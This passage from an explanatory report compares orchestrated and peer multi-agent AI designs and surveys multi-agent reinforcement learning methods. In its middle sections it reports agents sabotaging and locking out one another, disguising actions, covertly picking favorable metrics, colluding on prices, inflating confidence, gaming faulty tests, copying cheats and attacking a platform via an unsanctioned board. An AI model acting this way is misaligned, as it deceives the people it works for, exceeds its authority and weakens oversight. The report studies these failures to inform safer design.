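Despite the paper's title, these results are weak evidence for decentralization in general. The two procedures with the least central structure came last, about 20 percent below the coordinator. The sequential procedure has no manager, but the designer still fixes the order of the agents, which determines what each one can see. The sixteenth agent reads 15 finished outputs, while agents under a coordinator work at the same time and cannot read each other's. Dochkina also credits the finished outputs, which are more reliable than intentions, old records or one agent's plan. An orchestrator could give its subagents the same information by running them one after another, but the experiment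 did not test this.

In a separate comparison of eight agents, choosing their own roles raised the quality of Claude Sonnet 4.6's work by 3.5 percent over fixed roles but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6 percent. Dochkina concludes that weaker models need more structure. GLM-5 still did better taking turns than under a coordinator, so it may benefit from turns mainly because it can read earlier work. All the scores come from a language-model judge, which may favor longer answers, and nobody has yet checked a sample of them against human ratings.

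### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a team of 45 agents that searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Every agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt. The agents searched as peers and reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum, but a separate, central arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was valid and new.

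In the comparison group, agents worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code. With the model Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 102,000 per flaw), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 310,000 per flaw).

The threefold difference mostly reflects where the agents looked. The independent agents had to stay in each project's core directories, while the team found about half of its flaws elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. The team's freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find may therefore have mattered more than the forum. Testing a third group with the same freedom but no forum would separate the two effects.

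The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens, so a company that wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to run both. The agents in the team built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that coordinated searches will eventually outperform independent ones. Searching for flaws is an unusually easy job for peers, because an agent that misses one does not spoil the other agents' work.

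### When every agent makes the same choice

Copies of one model tend to act alike when they have similar contexts, even if they have many options. The 30 agents could choose any branch name, but 18 chose the same one. At that rate, two more agents would both pick that name 36 percent of the time (0.6²). In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could communicate each had to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which produces realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

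Similar choices do the most damage when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth, with no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. This might help a single agent get ahead of rivals that wait longer between requests, but when all the agents did it, they flooded the system. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

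People run into this problem too, but small differences between them often resolve it. If two colleagues reach for the same task, one usually speaks first, has more experience or would rather do something else. Two copies of a model with the same prompt may have no such difference. If both notice the clash, both may give way, see that the task is free again and return to it at the same time. The randomness in a model's output can eventually separate them, but the branch names suggest this may not happen quickly.

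The designer can make the agents differ. Adding a different number from 1 to 30 to each agent's branch name would have prevented every clash without any messages between agents. For a crowded queue, each agent could wait a random time before trying again, and wait longer after each failure. A program should generate the random number, because a model asked to pick one may tend to pick the same few each time.

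The more successful systems described above all break ties. In Carlini's project, Git accepted only one claim to each task, and random sets of kernel files later led the agents to different bugs. Dochkina's agents have a fixed order. In one of DeLM's runs, two agents independently began adjusting the same measurements of an optical device. One of them saw the other's claim in the log, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design.

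Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on models from more than one company. The app's agent and the server's agent have already read different things, so they are less likely to make identical choices than 30 agents that start from one prompt.

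## What happens when subagents have conflicting goals

In most of the experiments described so far, the agents shared a goal and failed because they lacked information or made clashing choices. Subagents can also have conflicting goals. The economic model represents this conflict with one number, the own-task bias λ, and takes it as given. In AI agents, the bias can come from their instructions, the people they act for, how a system scores them, or flaws in their training.

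### Sources of conflict

An instruction can bias an agent through what it leaves out. Anthropic gives the example of a request for new shoes, which has unstated limits on size, budget and time. The agent may pursue the literal request at the expense of everything else the person cares about.

A literal reading differs from a standing preference, which an agent brings to every task whatever its instructions. A designer can tell them apart by swapping the instructions of two subagents. A standing preference would persist after the swap, but if the agent that argued for the server now argues just as hard for the app, the bias came from the instruction, and a better instruction may remove it.

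Some agents are deliberately biased because they act for different people or organizations (their principals). *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes products that negotiate a user's bills or call small businesses to ask about prices. Telling a bill-negotiating agent to give the phone company's interests the same weight as the user's would defeat its purpose.

Scoring can bias agents even when their instructions don't. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that use only the contributions agents report being most confident in. When agents were rewarded for being selected, they raised their reported confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, although their evidence had not changed. As a result, 95.8 percent of eligible agents crossed the selection cutoff. A penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the increase to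 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed it.

The penalty works poorly near the cutoff because it grows with the square of the exaggeration, while an agent gets the full reward as soon as it crosses the cutoff. If selection is worth 0.05 and overstating confidence by 0.1 reduces the payoff by 0.01, an agent just below the cutoff gains by exaggerating. Zhou and colleagues then deducted the value of selection from the agents' payoffs. Among agents with a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report, 2.1 percent crossed the cutoff with the deduction and 75.3 percent without it. To set the deduction, the designer must know what selection is worth to an agent, which is easier when the system provides the reward than when it comes from outside.

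Training is the most likely source of a standing preference. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reviews research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Models that learn to do this in training may also do it on unrelated tasks, and penalties can teach them to hide it.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines scheming as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance a goal that conflicts with the principal's. Under this definition, a server's agent is not scheming if it omits a fact because the fact seems irrelevant.

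### Three agents, three languages

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which the conflict came entirely from instructions. Three copies of one model had access to the same Python program, and each had orders to rewrite it in a different language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each of several Claude models.

Agents running on every model quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They cut off one another's access, shut down competing programs and disguised what they were doing. Some reasoned that the others might be real colleagues and that locking them out could do harm, but decided that an endless fight would be worse.

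Anthropic classified the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one agent gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Some episodes were never settled. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 episodes ended in a truce.

Agents had to recognize that the others were following incompatible instructions and weren't hostile before they could reach a truce. They often left written apologies, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached a truce within two hours.

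The 98 percent figure measures how the conflicts ended, so it is a poor measure of the damage done along the way. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster and are not necessarily better at coordinating.

A truce between agents also may not give the principal what it wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and let the winner keep the program. In one, the agent assigned to the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents conceded and abandoned their instructions. Nobody had authorized the agents to choose the language, though Rust may have been a sensible choice.

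All three agents in an episode were copies of one model, so none had a standing preference for its own language that the others lacked. But the differences between models suggest that training affects how an agent responds to a conflict. Anthropic thinks agents need to consider what the others are trying to do and have the judgment to stop and defer to a human when their instructions are ambiguous.

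### Slanted reports

The migration agents could act directly on one another's work. An agent that can only send messages must influence the decision through its reports, and economists expect a biased agent to reveal only a rough range instead of exactly what it knows.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) tested that prediction with the same mathematical model as the budget example. Eight language models played the sender, who knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to choose a somewhat higher one. The experiment produced 39,569 messages, with the gap between the two numbers (the bias) ranging from 0 to 0.12.

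The models stated the true number plus their bias, instead of hiding the number in a range or reporting it honestly. For example, a model with a bias of 0.12 would report a true number of 0.40 as "0.52". A receiver that knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. At that bias, theory allows only two meaningful messages, which would carry 18 percent of the available information on the study's measure. The models' messages carried about 82 percent. Instructions that emphasized honesty or the sender's own payoff made almost no difference.

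Some of the models could produce the messages that theory predicts. When the researchers told the models how many ranges to use, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, while the others almost never did. The reasoning models may have reproduced a memorized textbook solution instead of working it out. The models had no incentive to use that solution unprompted, because the receiver was a statistical program already fitted to each sender's messages, and a vaguer message would only have increased the sender's loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore leave open what models would do if vaguer messages reduced the sender's loss.

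If subagents do behave this way, the case for delegating to them is weaker than theory suggests. In the budget example, with a bias of 0.1, an orchestrator that subtracts the bias from the report loses almost nothing. One that believes the report loses about 0.01, the same as if it had let the agent decide. Theory predicts a larger loss, 0.031, when the orchestrator acts on strategic messages. The behavior also resembles the exaggeration assumed in the earlier calculation for credulous receivers, where centralization did better at every bias shown.

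Real reports are harder to correct because most contain more than one number. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play both sides of job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts and gained if the receiver overestimated some of them. The receiver could pay to check a few. Models that were good at persuading tended to be poor at judging, and vice versa, so a designer should not assume one model suits both roles.

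Mahmud and colleagues changed the rules for one pair of models to isolate the effect of checking, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing and the sender lost nothing by making claims, the sender invented and exaggerated far more, and the receiver's judgments were the least accurate. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about everything the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing things but left out unfavorable facts. These results come from only one pair of models, but they fit the earlier argument about requiring subagents to attach tool results.

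Overlapping knowledge provides another check. Anthropic tested a model that received reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied. The reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. The model made 10 to 15 decisions in each episode without being warned that a scout might lie. Anthropic compared it with a rule that trusts every scout and a rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models closed more of the gap between naive trust and perfect detection.

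The economists' model rules out this kind of check because only the subagent itself knows its own conditions. A designer can create some overlap by having a second subagent read the billing program, though this means processing the same file twice. The check fails if both agents misread the file in the same way or agree in advance on what to report.

Peers also need to know what the others intend to do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in games where each player publicly announces a move and then privately chooses one. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make the promises they broke. The result is better evidence of how little weight models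 give nonbinding statements than of how often they deceive.

Messages can help even when nothing enforces them. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small models play four games for ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When players could exchange one sentence before each move, they changed their moves between rounds 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent without messages. They also cooperated more and earned more. Much of the improvement came from two models that mostly alternated between the two moves when they could not talk, which stronger models may not do.

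### Agreements between peers

A channel that helps peers cooperate can also help them collude against others. Anthropic tested this with a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same product. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. Customers in such a game buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down toward the wholesale price.

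When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war would hurt them all, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

Equal prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion, since competitors with equal costs should also charge the same amount. How far prices stay above cost matters more, but Anthropic's account gives no price levels for the version without a channel. The version with explicit agreements is clearer evidence of collusion.

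In the pricing game, the agreement benefited the sellers and harmed customers. Within one company, a similar agreement among subagents could harm the principal. For example, if an orchestrator auctions tasks to subagents that keep their earnings and share a forum, they could agree on a minimum bid. The app's agent and the server's agent could also both report that a common format is impossible, to save themselves some work. They would then be using the forum to hide the facts about poor connections and the billing program instead of exchanging them.

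An orchestrator that can read the channel might discover an explicit agreement. Closing the channel would make agreement harder but may not prevent it if the agents can observe one another's actions. Copies of one model may need little communication, since they tend to act alike. But acting alike can also hurt them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could communicate, yet all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

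### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also act against the principal without agreeing to anything. Vaid studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report a task they could not complete. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the fault, but it cheated if it wrote code to pass that test.

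When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Teams were not randomly assigned to see a cheat, so problems that made cheating tempting could account for part of the gap. A later experiment avoided this confound by planting cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 percent with GPT-4.1.

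Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The spread of cheating therefore depends on the model, although Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more likely to copy cheats than an OpenAI model.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. They could still see in the rejected code a way to pass the test. When an audit note said that the system had reversed its acceptance of a cheat, copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent.

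Warnings worked much better when they came early. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82 percent copied one that the system had accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. The gap narrowed to 39 versus 32 percent when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Restarting with an empty context may therefore discard both bad habits and the reasons behind the earlier work.

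In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbors, with no labels showing what the system had accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. About a third of the agents worked on the second problem, and none of them cheated, so exposure to cheating is not enough by itself to make agents cheat.

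Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar process in a group where no cheat was planted. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked its mathematical proofs. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. Some agents reported the cheating, but according to Vaid they lacked the tools to stop it.

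METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an evaluation scored them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board changed their behavior.

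### Comparison with the economic model

Alonso and colleagues predict that centralization performs better when subagents are strongly biased and their decisions need to match. The migration experiment is an extreme case of both conditions, because the program could not be in three languages at once and each agent worked only for its own language. The peers' wasteful fights fit the prediction, but they are weak support for it because Anthropic had no orchestrator for comparison. The "CEO" prompt in its game-building experiment doesn't provide that comparison, because those agents had a common goal.

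The model also leaves out the conditions that made the migration so destructive, where agents could interfere with one another's work and had no reason, on a literal reading of their instructions, to avoid a clash. In the model, each subagent controls only its own format and loses something from a mismatch, so even a completely selfish one has a reason to compromise. Limiting each migration agent's access would have prevented much of the sabotage under either architecture, but someone would still have had to choose the language.

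The model assumes that peers use their messages only to choose formats, so it also leaves out collusion and the spread of cheating. Both are reasons to control what subagents can see of one another's work. If subagents communicate only through an orchestrator, a cheat reaches the others only when the orchestrator passes it on. Vaid did not test this, because the reviewer in the experiment left rejected cheats in the record for everyone to read. An orchestrator could also spread a cheat more widely than any single neighbor could, if it accepted the cheat and sent it to every subagent as an example of good work.

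In the model, the center's goal is the best total result, but a real orchestrator may itself be biased. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that labels showing a subagent's model family influenced which subagents orchestrators got advice from. They also found that when one subagent made a risky recommendation and another contradicted it, orchestrators acted on the recommendation in 72 percent of cases.

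None of these experiments compares peers with conflicting goals to the same agents directed by an unbiased orchestrator. A direct test could repeat the migration with three peers that know about each other from the start, then add a neutral orchestrator with the authority to choose the language. In a third version, the orchestrator would be instructed to favor Rust. If the neutral orchestrator did better than the peers and the biased one did not, the benefit would come from impartiality rather than from central authority alone.

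## Training agents together so that they can act apart

Agents that have trained together may need fewer messages, because each has learned what the others will do. Fire crews drill partly so that nobody has to discuss who takes the hose. If the app's agent and the server's agent trained on thousands of software projects and earned a reward only when the two halves worked together, they would probably settle on a convention, such as always sending prices in cents. The app would then stop showing a $20 item at $2,000, even if neither agent mentioned the unit. A shared reward may also weaken each agent's bias toward its own half.

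Joint training can give agents conventions that replace messages about how each one behaves, but they still need messages about facts that an agent learns only while doing a task. If one customer's billing program needs an unusual layout, for example, the agent working on the app can't know this from its training.

In centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE), agents can use information about the whole system during training, but afterwards each acts on its own observations. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes CTDE as the dominant coordination model in its field. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that CTDE has no formal definition, and counts any information or coordination available only during learning as part of the centralized training. The idea goes back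 to team theory, in which a planner works out a solution for the whole team and gives each member its part before the job starts.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), defined as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The agents | The app's agent and the server's agent |
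| S | The possible states of the world | The code, the users' connections, the billing program's needs |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | Editing a file, running a test |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions | How the two agents' edits change the product |
| R | The team's reward for a state and a set of actions | How well the two halves work together |
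| Ωᵢ | The observations agent i can receive | Files and test results |
| O | The probability of each combination of observations | Which files and results each agent sees |
| H, γ | The number of steps, and the discount on later rewards | The deadline |

At every step, all the agents act at once, each receives its own observation, and the team receives one reward. Agent i keeps a history hᵢ of what it has done and observed. Its policy πᵢ maps each history to an action, so that aᵢ = πᵢ(hᵢ). The problem is to find the set of policies, one per agent, that maximizes the expected value of

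Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, a₁, …, aₙ)

where sₜ is the state at step t. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, the trouble came from biased agents. Here all the agents want the same thing, and the difficulty comes entirely from what each one cannot see.

### Why the best plan is out of reach

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, provided the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. This is proven, whereas most claims about hard problems depend on an unproved conjecture. If NEXP is larger than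 the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

An agent that has to act ten times, with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, may have seen any of 512 sequences of observations before its tenth action. Over the whole job it can face 1,023 different situations, and a policy specifies one of the two actions for each. The agent therefore has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, a number with 308 digits, and the planner has to choose a policy for each agent so that the policies fit together.

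A single controller with incomplete information has many possible policies too, but it can condense its history into probabilities over the possible states and plan from those. An agent on a team also has to anticipate the other agents, whose actions depend on histories it hasn't seen. The single controller's problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class no harder than NEXP and probably easier.

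The result of Bernstein and colleagues holds even when the two agents' observations, such as those of the app's agent and the server's agent, would together reveal the exact state. The proof uses a puzzle about tiling an enormous board. Each agent observes the position of one square, without seeing the other agent's, and names a tile for its own. The team is penalized if the two tiles break the puzzle's rules. Because the agents can't exchange messages, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is itself NEXP-complete.

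In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that letting agents communicate could improve their performance but did not change the worst-case complexity of any problem class in the study.

This is a weak argument for orchestrators, because software teams settle for good solutions to ordinary cases and the theorem is about solving the worst cases perfectly. An orchestrator would also face the easier problem only if it received every observation at once, and most orchestrators read summaries. The theorem does explain why the methods below are approximations.

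### A critic with everyone's information

All of these methods use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts toward those that lead to higher rewards. Many estimate a value Q, the total reward an agent can expect after taking a given action in a given situation.

Training becomes unstable when several agents learn at once. The app's agent may learn that dollars work well with the server's agent just as the server's agent switches to cents. From each agent's point of view, the environment keeps changing for no visible reason.

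MADDPG, the method that Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, deals with this by giving each agent two neural networks. The actor chooses the agent's actions, and the critic estimates their value. Training repeats four steps:

1. Each actor chooses an action using only its own agent's observation.
2. The system records all the observations, actions and rewards.
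3. Each critic learns to predict its agent's future reward from the observations and actions of every agent.
4. Each actor shifts toward actions that its critic rates more highly.

After training, the designer discards the critics and keeps the actors, which never needed anyone else's information.

The critics have a stable target because the probability of each next state depends on the current state and the actions taken, not on the policies that chose those actions. If a critic receives the server agent's actual choice as an input, it doesn't matter that the agent would have chosen differently last week. Each agent has its own critic, so the method also works when agents have different or opposing rewards. Amato reports that few people still use MADDPG itself, but that central critics are now widely used.

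### Which agent earned the reward

A shared reward measures how well the team did, but not how much each agent contributed. Older methods estimated an agent's contribution by comparing the team's reward with what it would have been if the agent had taken a default action. This usually requires an extra simulation for every agent, and someone has to choose the default.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a method called COMA that asks a central critic instead. It holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares the agent's action with the average over everything the agent might have done:

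Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) · Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)

Here a is the set of actions all the agents took, a₋ᵢ is the same set without agent i's action, and the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ, each weighted by the probability that agent i would take it.

Suppose a project is worth 10 points if both halves use cents and 2 if they differ. The server's agent has chosen cents, and the app's agent currently chooses cents 75 percent of the time, so the average outcome is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. Each of the app agent's choices is scored by subtracting this average from its outcome, which gives cents +2 and dollars −6. If a third agent writes poor documentation that takes 5 points off every outcome, the average also falls by 5, and the app agent's scores stay the same. If the average weren't subtracted, the app's agent would be penalized for the documentation.

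These scores guide learning over many attempts and rely on the critic's estimates, so they don't reliably show which agent caused a particular failure. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and could see only part of the map. The best agents were competitive with central controllers that had access to the full game state. Newer methods have outperformed COMA.

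### Splitting the team's value

A designer could also treat the whole team as one learner that picks everyone's actions. With ten agents and five actions each, that learner has 9,765,625 combinations to compare. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) found that this approach also tends to produce a "lazy agent". Once one of two agents has learned something useful, the other's experiments mostly get in its way and lower the team's reward, so the other learns to do nothing.

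Their method, VDN, assumes that the team's value is roughly a sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

In training, the system adds up the agents' values, compares the total with the team's reward and corrects all the agents' networks together. Each value depends on one agent's history and action, so the total is highest when every agent picks the action with its own highest value. Ten agents with five actions each need to compare only 50 values in total, and they don't have to communicate. In a set of two-player maze games, this did much better than the single central learner or agents that learned separately.

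QMIX, from Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), replaces the sum with a more flexible rule. The team's value can be any function of the agents' values that never falls when one of them rises:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

A "mixing network" with no negative weights enforces this condition. Other networks set those weights from the full state, so how much an agent's value counts can vary greatly between situations. The designer needs the mixing network only for training.

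Rashid and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-step game. One agent first chooses which of two games the pair will play. The first game always gives a reward of 7. The second gives 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN approximates the second game by adding a separate value for each agent, and its closest fit values both choosing B at about 6.5, so it chooses the first game and gets 7. QMIX can represent the second game exactly, because switching to B never lowers the reward, so it chooses that game and gets 8.

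### A game that a sum gets wrong

Sometimes a choice is good only if the other agent makes it too. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The team scores 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Choosing A might stand for switching to a new data format that is better for everyone but breaks the product if only one agent switches.

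While the agents explore at random, an agent that picks A has a one in three chance that its partner also picks A, so A averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.3. B and C each average (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. A sum must give each action one value, whatever the other agent does, so A gets the lowest value. Both agents then avoid A, and the team gets 0 instead of 8.

| Joint choice | True payoff | Closest sum | What QMIX learned | Another monotone fit |
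|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.2 | −8 | 8 |
| Only one chooses A | −12 | −4.9 | −8 | −6 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total squared error | | 455 | 320 | 288 |

QMIX has trouble because A is better than B when the partner picks A, and worse when the partner doesn't. QMIX requires that the team's value never fall when an agent's value rises, so it can't represent both facts. In the experiments by Son and colleagues, it failed to learn the first, which it needed to find the best joint action. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) reports almost the same numbers.

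That paper attributes the failure to the monotone structure, which is only part of the explanation. The values in the last column of the table also satisfy QMIX's condition, fit the payoffs better than the values QMIX learned, and lead both agents to choose A. A monotone mix therefore doesn't always miss the best joint choice. It did here partly because training produced a worse fit than the structure allowed.

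The outcome also depends on how often the partner tries A. If the partner chooses A with probability p, choosing A earns 20p − 12 on average and avoiding it earns −12p, so A earns more when p exceeds 3/8. A partner choosing at random among three actions picks A with probability 1/3, which is slightly too low. With only two actions, the probability would be 1/2, and even a simple sum would give the right answer.

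QTRAN, Son and colleagues' alternative, learns the true joint values separately, without restricting their form. It then trains the individual values so that each agent's highest-valued action is its part of the best joint action. In the game above, it learned the payoffs almost exactly and chose A. The difference also appeared in a pursuit game, where predators scored by catching prey together and lost points for catching it alone. With four predators and large penalties, those trained with VDN or QMIX learned to run away from the prey. Amato notes that later methods often outperform QTRAN, including QPLEX, which can in principle represent any task where the agents' individual best actions together form the team's best action.

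Even a perfect training method fails when the agents lack a fact that appears only at run time. *QTRAN++* (2020) includes a game in which a coin flip decides whether both agents should choose A or both should choose B, and neither agent can see the coin. The best they can do is to always choose A, which has the higher payoff when it is right. A message from somebody who had seen the coin would improve their results more than any amount of further training.

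### Is central training worth the trouble?

Agents that learn separately often do better than theory suggests. Rashid and colleagues call independent Q-learning a "surprisingly strong benchmark", although QMIX beat it in their tests.

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) challenged the use of central critics more directly in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier researchers had assumed that central critics improve cooperation and stabilize learning, but had not compared their methods with versions that used local critics. Lyu and colleagues proved that, once the critics have finished learning, both kinds push each agent's policy in the same direction on average, but the central critic adds more noise.

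The game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0 shows why. A central critic correctly assigns a value of 8 to both agents choosing A. But each agent controls only its own action, so it learns the value of A averaged over its partner's choices, which is still −5.3. A local critic gives −5.3 every time. The central critic gives 8 or −12 depending on what the partner did, with the same average and a standard deviation of 9.4. With either critic, the agent gradually chooses A less often. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, local critics often did better.

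The main reply is that real critics never finish learning. A local critic must estimate an average that shifts whenever another agent changes its behavior, while a central critic receives each agent's actual choice as input. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between noise and bias, in which no design is best on every task. Critics that use the true state instead of the agents' histories can push policies in the wrong direction. Critics that use both are the noisiest in theory but often work well because their values are easier to learn.

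The theorem also covers only critics, not all central training. QTRAN, for example, trains centrally and does find the 8. Some "independent" learners are not fully independent. In the baseline used by Foerster and colleagues, all the agents share one actor network and one critic network, so whatever one agent learns changes the others. Amato treats shared parameters as a form of CTDE. If these agents do nearly as well as agents with a central critic, that may show only that sharing a network already provides much of the benefit.

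Copies of a language model share all their parameters, so they have this advantage from the start, but they also tend to make identical choices. Sunehag and colleagues found the same problem in agents with shared weights. Where roles had to differ, they solved it by adding an identifying label to each agent's observations.

### Language models that learn to collaborate

Most language-model agents coordinate by following prompts. In the system behind Claude's research feature, for example, the prompt specified the subagents' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this reliance on prompts would not last. It compared such instructions to "let's think step by step", a phrase that users added to prompts until better training made it unnecessary.

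MAGRPO, a method from 2025, is close to CTDE in the original sense. Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) explain in *History Matters* that MAGRPO and a later method, CoLLM, use multi-agent reinforcement learning to improve how each model does its own task within a fixed procedure for collaborating. In one of MAGRPO's coding tasks, one model writes a helper function while another writes the main function that can call it, and both learn from the quality of the combined program. Training changes the models but not the division of labor, which the designer sets, and no orchestrator directs the models as they write. Training improved the models' joint work on writing and coding tasks.

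These tasks suit the method because the labor is divided the same way every time, so a model can learn what kind of helper function its partner tends to write. But an app and a server for a new customer involve more details that no convention could cover in advance.

By contrast, *History Matters* trains agents only to choose whether to do a task, delegate it or stay idle. The agents can already do the work, and their policies for doing it stay fixed. In the simplest version, agent A can delegate to the cheaper agent B, and B to the still cheaper agent C. In another, any agent can delegate to any other.

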